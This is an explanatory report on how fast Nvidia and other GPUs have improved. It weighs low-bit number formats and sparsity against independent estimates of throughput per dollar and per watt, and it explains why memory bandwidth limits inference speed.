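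## Do fewer bits and skipped zeros count as real progress?

Dally attributes half of Nvidia's thousandfold gain to storing numbers in fewer bits and skipping zeros. Critics doubt that this belongs on a trend line with other gains, because a 4-bit operation isn't equivalent to a 16-bit one. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes operations of different precision, and that the resulting estimate of GPU progress is nearly double their own.

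Defenders reply that buyers value operations only for the answers they produce. If a model's answers are as good with 4-bit numbers, the user gets them sooner or more cheaply, and the gain is real. Merritt, writing for Nvidia, makes the same case for sparsity, which he describes as a way to simplify a model without making it less accurate.

The dispute suggests testing each technique by running the same task to the same output quality and counting only the speed or savings that remain. On large models, using fewer bits mostly passes this test, though the gain is smaller than peak throughput implies, while skipping zeros has mostly failed it so far.

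### How a floating-point number works

A floating-point number has three parts, much like a number in scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent sets a power of two, and the remaining bits, the fraction, fill in the digits. Apart from zero and the very smallest values,

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

so 6 is 1.5 × 2². More exponent bits widen the range of values, and more fraction bits put neighbouring values closer together.

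| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 0.0000000000000002 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 has the same number of bits as FP16 but uses more of them for range. That suits training, where some values are extremely small and their exact digits matter little. FP8 comes in two versions, named after their numbers of exponent and fraction bits.

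Halving the bits in each number halves the data moved from memory to the arithmetic circuits. The multipliers shrink too, so throughput usually doubles and sometimes more than doubles. On Blackwell Ultra, a later version of Blackwell, FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8.

### Sharing a scale

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, which is too coarse to be useful on its own. Block scaling makes the format usable by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale, which the chip stores separately.

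The two main versions are MXFP4, an open industry standard, and Nvidia's NVFP4. In MXFP4, each group of 32 numbers shares a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses groups of 16, stores each group's scale in FP8, and adds an FP32 scale for the whole matrix. With the scales included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

Suppose a block contains the values 9, −4.7, 1.4 and 0.3. The largest has to fit within FP4's limit of 6, so the scale is 9/6, or 1.5. The chip divides each value by 1.5, rounds to the nearest FP4 value, and multiplies by 1.5 when it uses the number. MXFP4 can't store a scale of 1.5, so it has to round up to 2.

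| Original value | Divided by 1.5 | Nearest FP4 value | Result in NVFP4 | Result in MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| −4.7 | −3.13 | −3 | −4.5 | −4 |
| 1.4 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.3 rounds to zero in both formats because it shares a block with a 9. An unusually large value reduces the precision of the other values in its block, so NVFP4 uses smaller blocks.

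### Training with 8 and 4 bits

Eight-bit training came first. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, largely in FP8, an eight-bit format. For that model, FP8 speeds up the arithmetic and saves about 16 gigabytes of memory per GPU, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

Four-bit training is harder. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was less than 1% worse for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% worse near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics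 and about three points worse on coding, a gap the researchers suspected was noise.

The researchers kept 16% of that model's linear layers in BF16, because training broke down when every linear layer used 4-bit numbers (FP4). Linear layers do most of the multiplying, so this limits the speed-up. FP4 has four times the peak throughput of BF16 on the first Blackwell systems, but if 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16, the whole job runs only 2.8 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16.

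Later work used bigger models. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. To estimate the effect on loss, the company copied the model at three points in the run and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% worse than the copies'. This check is indirect, because a copy already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits may not recover everything that a model trained in 16 bits from the start would have learned. Switching the smaller *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) to 8 bits late in training improved its loss but not its task scores.

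The method for training in 4 bits still isn't settled. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final losses were less than 1.2% and 0.81% worse than in BF16. When they put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments with 4-bit training are poor evidence.

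Much of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* includes a comparison closer to the test of equal quality, because it uses a standard benchmark that measures how long a model takes to train to a set quality. With NVFP4, 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs finished in 64.6 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as an earlier FP8 entry. The gain is substantial but well short of the threefold difference in peak throughput, and the two entries may have differed in more than their number format.

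### What is a 4-bit operation worth?

Research on scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, offers a way to put a value on lower precision. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model. In the form given by *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), with the symbols renamed,

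loss ≈ A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E, where N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. γ sets how quickly a model's performance falls as bits are removed. If γ were 2, an 8-bit model would perform like one with 98% of its parameters, and a 4-bit model like one with 86%.

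Suppose 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 8-bit. In the same computing time, a developer could train a 4-bit model with twice as many parameters as an 8-bit one, and it would have 1.76 times as many effective parameters. A 4-bit operation is then worth less than an 8-bit one, as the critics insist, but more than half as much, so the switch still helps. The exact loss per operation depends on the training method. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a better method, which had its best trade-off at about 4 bits.

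Kumar and colleagues also found that quantization after training, which means converting a finished model to fewer bits, does more damage the more data the model was trained on. Eventually, extra training data makes the converted model worse. This is a serious objection to assuming that any model can be converted, because developers train on ever more data.

One remedy is to train the model to cope with rounding errors before the conversion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rounded many of its weights to FP4 during the last stage of training, but still ran the training arithmetic in FP8. Here FP4 saved memory and sped up the finished model, but it did not give 4-bit speed in training.

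### Running finished models in 4 bits

The latest results for inference are mostly good, especially for large models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), converting a model from 16-bit BF16 to 4-bit NVFP4 lowered scores on seven benchmarks by an average of 0.6 points for a version with 375 billion parameters and 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, lost 3.8 points on school mathematics problems and 1.3 on a test of general knowledge. A good score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that a 4-bit model can still do mathematics.

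Long tasks are a harder test because small errors can build up over many steps of reasoning, as *ReSET* (2026) warns. Nvidia ran its own models on such tasks in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). One model solved 52.2% of a set of real software problems in both formats. In 4 bits it scored 2.4 points lower on tasks in a computer terminal and 1.9 points higher on a set of office tasks. It also used about as many tokens per task in both formats, which matters because a model that needed twice as many to reach the same answer would lose much of its speed gain.

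Peak speed figures assume 4-bit arithmetic, which seems to cause most of the accuracy loss. A model multiplies its stored weights by activations, the intermediate values it computes while working on an answer, and 4-bit tensor cores need both in 4 bits. In a separate comparison on three benchmarks, K2-Horizon's largest model with 4-bit weights scored 0.75 points above the BF16 version when activations stayed at 16 bits, 0.07 below with 8-bit activations, and 0.74 below with 4-bit ones. Coarser weights are unlikely to have made the model better, so differences of this size are partly noise, but the results suggest that shrinking only the weights, which saves memory, loses almost no accuracy.

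"4-bit" is also a loose label. The NVFP4 release of *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) mixes 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit layers and averages 4.98 bits per weight. This reduces its size from 61.5 gigabytes to 20.9, a factor of 2.9 rather than the 4 that the label implies. Its median loss of accuracy was under 1%.

Some of the credit belongs to software, because 4-bit circuits are of little use until somebody works out how to keep models accurate on them. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the choice of conversion method can affect accuracy as much as the choice between MXFP4 and NVFP4. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes two simple techniques that cut the gap between the formats from 10% to under 1% on average.

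### Skipping zeros

Nvidia's form of sparsity is called 2:4 because the chip can skip multiplications only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero.

A chip might have to multiply the weights 0.8, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6 by the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 1 and add the results. The full calculation is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.9. To use 2:4 sparsity, a developer replaces the two weights closest to zero with zeros. The chip then stores only 0.8, −0.6 and their positions, and computes 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. It does two multiplications instead of four, and the answer is off by 0.1.

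The weights in a trained model are rarely exactly zero, so the hardware usually has nothing to skip. Developers first have to prune the model by forcing half of its weights to zero, and then usually retrain it to recover lost accuracy.

Without retraining, 2:4 pruning, which removes two weights in every four, severely reduces accuracy. In *SlideSparse* (2026), it cut a small model's average accuracy to 15.3%, while removing only two weights in every eight left it at 51.6%.

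Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, asked whether a developer should prune a model or drop to the next lower precision, since each nominally doubles the speed. Compared with plain FP8, pruning at 16 bits gave 5 to 16 times the error and ran slower on all three GPUs tested. Rounding changes every value slightly, and each extra bit halves that error, but extra bits can't recover the values that pruning deletes.

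Pruning can speed up a model that already uses the lowest precision its chip supports. On an H100, Qin compared an ordinary FP8 model with a pruned one that other developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens. The pruned model processed prompts 27% faster and generated answers 16 to 18% faster, with no significant difference on mathematics problems. A pruned model that Qin retrained on just 1 billion tokens predicted text about as well as the other pruned model but solved only half as many of the mathematics problems. Common measures of text prediction can therefore overstate how well a pruned model works.

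Other tests found similar speed-ups. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), a pruned model ran 1.24 times as fast on an older Nvidia GPU, and in *UniPruning* (2025), one ran 1.27 times as fast on an H200. *SpenseGPT* (2026) found that individual matrix multiplications on a B200 ran nearly twice as fast only with large batches, and that small batches sometimes ran slower than without sparsity. AMD's MI300A also supports 2:4 sparsity, but *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) found no meaningful speed-up on the layers of a language model.

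Few people use the feature. Red Hat (2024) announced fast 2:4 support for vLLM, a popular free program for running language models. Qin reports that vLLM's maintainers removed the support in 2026 because few users relied on it.

Nvidia hopes to change this with its Rubin GPUs. At Hot Chips 2026 the company presented "adaptive sparsity", an optional setting that skips near-zero values as the model runs. Nvidia said that most models need no retraining and showed benchmark scores close to those of the full calculation, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If independent tests confirm this, the main objection to sparsity would no longer apply to Rubin, though it would still apply to the figures for earlier chips.

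### What the data sheets advertise

Sparse figures have nonetheless been the headline figures for years. On the H100's data sheet, NVIDIA marks the sparse FP8 figure with an asterisk and explains only in a footnote that it is "shown with sparsity".

The labels for Rubin are easier to misread. Nvidia lists 50,000 trillion operations per second for "NVFP4 inference" and 35,000 trillion for "NVFP4 training". According to the footnotes, the first figure is sparse and the second dense, so the difference doesn't show that the chip is better at inference. Nvidia also describes the 50,000 as five times Blackwell's figure, which implies a comparison with Blackwell's dense figure of 10,000. When both chips are measured the same way, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast without sparsity and 2.5 times as fast with it.

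The next table compares the H100 of 2022 with Rubin four years later, using Nvidia's figures in trillions of operations per second. Figures for the H100's older formats come from Tübingen ML Cloud, a German university computing service.

| What is compared | H100 | Rubin | Gain in four years | Annual factor | Speed relative to Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures (FP8 and NVFP4, both sparse) | 3,958 | 50,000 | 12.6 | 1.88 | 1.8 |
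| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 | 1.72 | 1.6 |
| FP16, dense | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 1.42 | 1.0 |
| FP32 | 67 | 130 | 1.9 | 1.18 | 0.5 |
| FP64 | 34 | 33 | 0.97 | 0.99 | No gain |

Depending on the row, a comparison of the same two chips shows progress at nearly twice the speed of Moore's law, at exactly its speed, or no progress at all. The FP8 row is the most useful for AI, because developers widely trust the format and neither figure includes sparsity, but it still compares Rubin, which has two dies, with the single-die H100.

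### Users who need every digit

The bottom row matters to scientists who simulate things like the climate or the airflow around a wing. Their programs may repeat a calculation millions of times, and small rounding errors can grow until the result is useless. Many therefore need FP64, and a faster 4-bit circuit doesn't help them. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that FP64 has become a lower priority for Nvidia.

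Some of these users are worse off than the table suggests. The H100's tensor cores reach 67 trillion FP64 operations per second on matrix calculations, twice the only FP64 figure Nvidia lists for Rubin. Simulations limited by FP64 arithmetic should therefore not speed up on Rubin, but those that spend most of their time waiting for data should, because Rubin reads from memory 5.7 times as fast as the H100.

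## How fast have GPUs improved by independent counts?

The gain from the P100 to the B200 depends heavily on the choice of those two chips. A trend fitted to many chips is less sensitive to any single release. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and researchers at MIT have fitted such trends. Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve have made a simpler estimate. These groups' estimates of growth in throughput vary widely, but most of their estimates of growth in throughput per dollar are near or below the rate of Moore's law.

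### A trend through 102 chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues, the MIT group, collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. For each characteristic they fitted the curve

Y = α × e^(βt)

where Y is the characteristic (peak throughput, for instance), t is the year and α sets the starting level. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary linear regression can estimate. This slope is the log rate. For dense 16-bit throughput it is 0.484, so throughput grows by a factor of e^0.484, or 1.62, each year and doubles every 1.43 years.

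The researchers used tensor-core figures for every chip that has tensor cores, and they counted a GPU with two dies as one GPU. They left out 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They also ran the same regressions on just the best performer of each year, 18 chips in all.

| Characteristic | Annual factor, all GPUs | Doubling time in years | Speed relative to Moore's law | Annual factor, best GPU of each year |
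|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 throughput, dense | 1.62 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.69 |
| FP16 throughput, with sparsity | 1.73 | 1.3 | 1.6 | |
| FP32 throughput, dense | 1.51 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.58 |
| FP32 throughput, with sparsity | 1.61 | 1.5 | 1.4 | |
| FP64 throughput, GPUs with many FP64 circuits | 1.40 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| FP64 throughput, GPUs with few | 1.20 | 3.8 | 0.5 | |
| Memory size | 1.23 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
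| Memory bandwidth | 1.23 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Launch price | 1.15 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.23 |
| Rated power | 1.05 | 15 | 0.1 | 1.09 |

Throughput at 16 and 32 bits has clearly outpaced Moore's law. For the best GPUs it has grown 69% a year, only a little slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still held. Those processors got faster at roughly constant power and cost, but the best GPUs have become 23% more expensive and used 9% more power each year. The C870 was rated at 171 watts and the B300 at 1,100.

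The power trend for all GPUs is a poor guide to the top of the range. A standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300. The fitted line explains 16% of the variation in power, compared with 91% for dense FP16 throughput.

### How far off is Huang's law?

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared their estimates with the version of Huang's law that Huang presented at Computex in 2024, which implies growth of 138% a year. Their dense estimate was 62% a year, and their highest, with sparsity, was 73%. On a logarithmic scale, Huang's version grows 1.8 times as fast as the dense estimate and 1.6 times as fast as the one with sparsity. Over eight years, 138% a year compounds to a thousandfold gain and 62% to a 48-fold gain.

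Some of the gap comes from the dates, because Huang's comparison includes the one-time jump that tensor cores brought in 2017. From that year to 2025, Nvidia's highest dense FP16 throughput rose only 18-fold, or 43% a year.

AMD's record over the same eight years looks much better, for the same kind of reason. Its best data-center GPU had about a fifth of the V100's FP16 throughput in 2017 and 1.12 times the B300's in 2025, a gain of roughly a hundredfold, or 1.78 times a year. But AMD added its version of tensor cores in 2020, so the period includes its one-time jump, while Nvidia's came just before the period began.

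The MIT rates also mix precisions to some extent, which the researchers criticize in Huang's law. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the FP16 trend uses their 32-bit figures for the earlier years. This fairly reflects what buyers got, since the older chips did 16-bit work at 32-bit speed, but the trend still includes one halving of the bits. If that halving doubled throughput, it accounts for at least six of the 62 percentage points. The FP32 trend has a similar flaw, because from 2020 it counts TF32, a 19-bit format that tensor cores use in place of full 32-bit numbers.

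### Memory has fallen behind

A GPU can't process data faster than its memory delivers it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read or write per second, grew only 23% a year. It got one large boost in 2016, when Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor. The highest bandwidth available rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second in one generation of GPUs.

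The C870 could do about 4.5 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, while the B300 can do about 290. A program must therefore do far more arithmetic on each piece of data than it once did, or most of the extra circuits sit idle. Engineers call this the memory wall. Storing numbers in fewer bits eases the problem, but figures for 16-bit throughput don't reflect this benefit.

### What a dollar buys

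Launch prices rose 15% a year across all the GPUs, which cancels much of the gain in throughput:

1.62 / 1.15 = 1.41

Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted throughput per dollar directly, using the 68 GPUs for which they could find a price. For dense FP16, it grew 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.03 years. By this count, the number of 16-bit operations per second that a dollar buys has grown at about the rate of Moore's law.

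With sparsity, FP16 throughput per dollar grew 49.7% a year, but few users can get that benefit. The figure for dense FP32 was 31.3%, slower than Moore's law. Memory improved much more slowly, with bandwidth per dollar growing 7.8% a year and capacity per dollar 9.0%. Per dollar, the best GPU of each year improved two or three percentage points a year more slowly than the whole range, because its price rose faster.

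These figures use prices that are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would add a few percentage points a year, which would put dense FP16 slightly ahead of Moore's law, but nowhere near twice as fast.

A separate calculation supports the result. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of keeping AI-generated content, fits a trend to Epoch AI's data on data-center GPUs and estimates that the price of dense FP16 throughput fell 30% a year, so the same money bought about 43% more throughput each year. The most recent data point is a B200 at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion operations per second, or about $18 per trillion operations per second.

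### What a watt buys

GPUs have improved faster per watt than per dollar. In the MIT data, dense FP16 throughput per watt grew 55.4% a year for the best GPUs. It doubled every 1.57 years, 1.3 times as fast as Moore's law. The rate for all GPUs is nearly the same.

Computing per unit of electricity is rising faster than computing per dollar of hardware, so the purchase price should make up a growing share of the cost of computing over a chip's life. Del Sozzo and colleagues draw this implication but say it needs confirmation. The reasoning depends on electricity prices and the working life of chips staying roughly constant.

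Earlier estimates of efficiency gains are lower. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis of more than 4,000 GPUs in which throughput per watt doubled every three to four years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a doubling time of three years for machine learning chips, counting FP32 without tensor cores. Rahman later estimated a doubling every two years in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. All of these rates are far below the 5.9 times a year that Huang claimed in March 2026, but he was counting tokens from whole systems at one response speed.

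### Epoch AI's counts

In 2022, Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, most of which were not data-center chips. FP32 throughput per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable AI models, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years is too wide to conclude that these GPUs improved faster than the rest.

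Epoch AI also doubted that the faster figure reflected better technology, because AI laboratories had more money to spend each year and may have moved from average GPUs to better ones. Its best estimate was that throughput per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, and it called the 2018 version of Huang's law, a 25-fold improvement in five years, strongly overstated. Even without dividing by price, throughput in this data set doubled only every 2.31 years.

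The 2023 study focused instead on 47 chips that had trained notable models, including Google's own AI chips. FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years and throughput per dollar every 2.1 years. Epoch AI had tensor-core figures for only seven or eight chips in each format, so it did not fit a trend to them. It reported the gain from tensor cores separately, on top of the trend. On average, they were about eight times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as ordinary FP32 on the same chip.

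Later versions, based on a database of more than 170 chips, changed little. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit throughput without tensor cores grew 36% a year. Epoch AI estimated that the cost-effectiveness of leading AI chips improved 30% a year.

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated quarterly purchases and prices for each of 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025. It then divided the total computing power by the total spending, which gives more weight to chips that sold in larger numbers. To compare number formats, it multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

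On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives that rate. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

Three years that include one such switch are weak evidence for a steady rate. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or about 40% a year. The fitted line gives 49% because performance per dollar was flat at the start and rose quickly at the end.

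Adjusting for bits doesn't remove all the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300, the most-bought chip at the end of 2025, runs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, so even after the adjustment, its 4-bit score is about 1.5 times its 8-bit score. Epoch AI rates the chip's performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so it must have used the 4-bit figure. Scored at 8 bits, the GB300 would offer slightly less per dollar than the GB200 it replaced. Growth between the first and last quarters would then drop to about 30% a year, though buyers who can run models in 4 bits get the higher rate.

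### Two gaming cards

The lowest well-known estimate comes from productivity economists. Baily, Byrne and colleagues estimated in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) that the price of computation fell 24% a year from 2007 to 2024. They repeated the figure in a peer-reviewed article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026).

The estimate that the price of computing fell 24% a year comes from comparing two Nvidia gaming cards. The GeForce 8800 GT cost $349 in 2007 and did 0.3 trillion operations per second, while the GeForce RTX 4060 cost $299 in 2024 and did 15.1 trillion. The price of a trillion operations per second fell from $1,163 to about $20, a factor of 59 in 17 years. The 24% is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary price drop of 21% a year. A dollar therefore bought 27% more computing power each year, doubling every 2.9 years.

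Baily and colleagues plot many Nvidia and AMD cards and describe these two cards as representative of the broader trend. They also warn that the figures probably understate progress for AI, because design changes such as tensor cores reduce the number of ordinary operations that AI work needs. The newer card has tensor cores, but its figure of 15.1 trillion doesn't include them.

The same two cards show that transistor counts in cheap chips have grown more slowly than Moore's law predicts. The counts rose from 0.8 billion to 18.9 billion, doubling every 3.7 years. Throughput rose about 50-fold, roughly twice as much as the transistor count.

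### Why the studies differ

The table puts the estimates of throughput per dollar side by side. They lie between 0.7 and 1.2 times the speed of Moore's law.

| Source | Chips | What counts as throughput | Annual factor per dollar | Doubling time in years | Speed relative to Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 with sparsity | 1.50 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
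| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | FP16, dense | 1.41 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | FP32, dense | 1.31 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-center GPUs | FP16, dense | 1.43 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | FP32, no tensor cores | 1.33 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32, no tensor cores | 1.40 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
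| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 chips used in machine learning | FP32, no tensor cores | 1.39 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Best format, adjusted for bits | 1.49 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Baily and colleagues | 2 gaming cards, 2007 and 2024 | FP32, no tensor cores | 1.27 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Estimates of throughput growth differ much more. For 16-bit numbers, Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT estimate 62% a year and Epoch AI estimates 36%, mainly because they treat tensor cores differently. Epoch AI fits its trend to ordinary circuits and lists tensor cores separately, whereas the MIT group pools the two. The group argues that both kinds of circuit compete for the same space on the chip, so a designer can trade one for the other, as Nvidia did when it cut FP64 circuits from the B300.

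The effect is easier to see at 32 bits, where the two rates are 51% and 28% a year, a difference that compounds to about 20-fold over 18 years. According to Epoch AI, the H100's tensor cores handle 32-bit work in TF32 about seven times as fast as its ordinary circuits do. Tensor cores could therefore explain about two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

Pooling better describes what AI developers have gained, since they use tensor cores. Epoch AI's separation is safer for forecasting because the 2017 jump was a one-time gain.

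The choice of chips also affects the result. Del Sozzo and colleagues fairly object that Epoch AI's data give too much weight to chips that few people use for AI, but their own regression also counts each of the 102 models once, however many Nvidia sold. Only the 2026 analysis weights chips by spending, but this can make a change in what people buy look like a change in technology.

Prices are the weakest data in all of these studies. Nvidia doesn't usually publish a price for its best data-center GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop a third of their GPUs because they had no price for them. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers paid from reported deals and company statements. It estimated that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data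 centers, Epoch used what the companies pay to have them made, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

An error in price distorts a short trend far more than a long one. Suppose the newest chips sell for a fifth less than a study assumes, so that a dollar buys 25% more. If growth is measured from the first chip to the last, correcting the price would raise an 18-year growth rate by between one and two percentage points, and a rate from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 by about 12 points.

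### Peak figures are not measured speed

All these studies use peak throughput from specification sheets. Peak figures exist for nearly every chip since 2007, while no single AI benchmark covers the whole period. Researchers can also use peak figures to examine arithmetic and memory separately.

Real programs reach only part of a chip's peak performance. Epoch AI cites 20% to 70% for training AI models and 5% to 20% for common supercomputer work. Nvidia's peak figures assume the chip's boost clock, a speed it can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Rated power is also approximate, because it is neither the chip's average nor its maximum draw.

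Peak performance and actual speed grow at the same rate only when programs keep reaching the same share of the peak. A program that spends all its time waiting for data speeds up with memory bandwidth, at 23% a year, however quickly the arithmetic improves. Better software and faster links between chips can make programs speed up more than the peak does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of the world's chips had grown only 2.6-fold.

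## Do the gains appear when real AI models are run?

Peak figures apply only when a chip's arithmetic circuits never wait. A real model's performance also depends on memory, the links between chips, and software. On Nvidia's newest GPUs, training performance has improved less than the peak figures, while inference performance has often improved more, at least for customers who want fast answers from very large models.

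### Why the circuits wait

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU fetches the model's weights from memory and uses each in one multiplication and one addition. With a single user, the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic.

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, which makes 70 gigabytes of weights. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the most tokens it can write is

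3,350 / 70 = 48 per second

At that pace the chip does 6.7 trillion operations per second. Its dense 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion, so the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3% of the time.

| GPU and weights | Weights to read (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Most tokens per second for one user | Gain over the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 70 | 3,350 | 48 | |
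| B200, 8-bit | 70 | 8,000 | 114 | 2.4 |
| B200, 4-bit | 39 | 8,000 | 203 | 4.2 |

The last row assumes the weights are stored in NVFP4, at 4.5 bits each. This gain requires shrinking only the weights, and the arithmetic can stay at 8 or 16 bits. Headline peak performance rises fivefold from the H100 to the B200. A single user gets less than half of that increase from the new hardware alone, and most of it when the weights are shrunk too.

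Real systems fall short of these limits, partly because data takes a moment to start arriving after each memory request. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, but this delay hasn't improved. Software can exceed the limits, however. In speculative decoding, for example, a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, so one pass through the weights can produce several tokens.

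### Serving many users at once

Once a GPU has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for every waiting customer. If the H100 in the example serves 32 people, one pass through the weights produces 32 tokens. Total output rises to about 1,500 tokens per second, and each person still gets 48. This is why, as Tom's Hardware explains, GPUs are most productive when they serve many clients together.

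Arithmetic becomes the limit again when the calculations for all users take as long as reading the weights once. On this H100 that would happen at about 295 users, and any more would slow everyone down. A single H100 couldn't hold that many, because the weights leave only about 10 of its 80 gigabytes free and the GPU must store and read each user's conversation separately. Providers therefore spread large models over several GPUs, so the links between them matter too.

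A provider has to trade total output against the speed each user sees. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, it generated only 804 tokens per second, but each user got 161, and nine in ten saw the first token within 0.2 seconds. Total output differs 61-fold, so a throughput figure means little without the response speed. Epoch AI has also moved away from peak arithmetic as a measure of inference performance. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that includes memory and the links between chips.

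### Equal tasks and equal numbers of chips

MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 organizations, runs MLPerf, the AI industry's shared benchmark suite. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that in the training tests, every entrant trains the same model to a set quality, and the score is the time taken. A chip maker can use 4-bit arithmetic, but it gains nothing if the model fails to reach the target.

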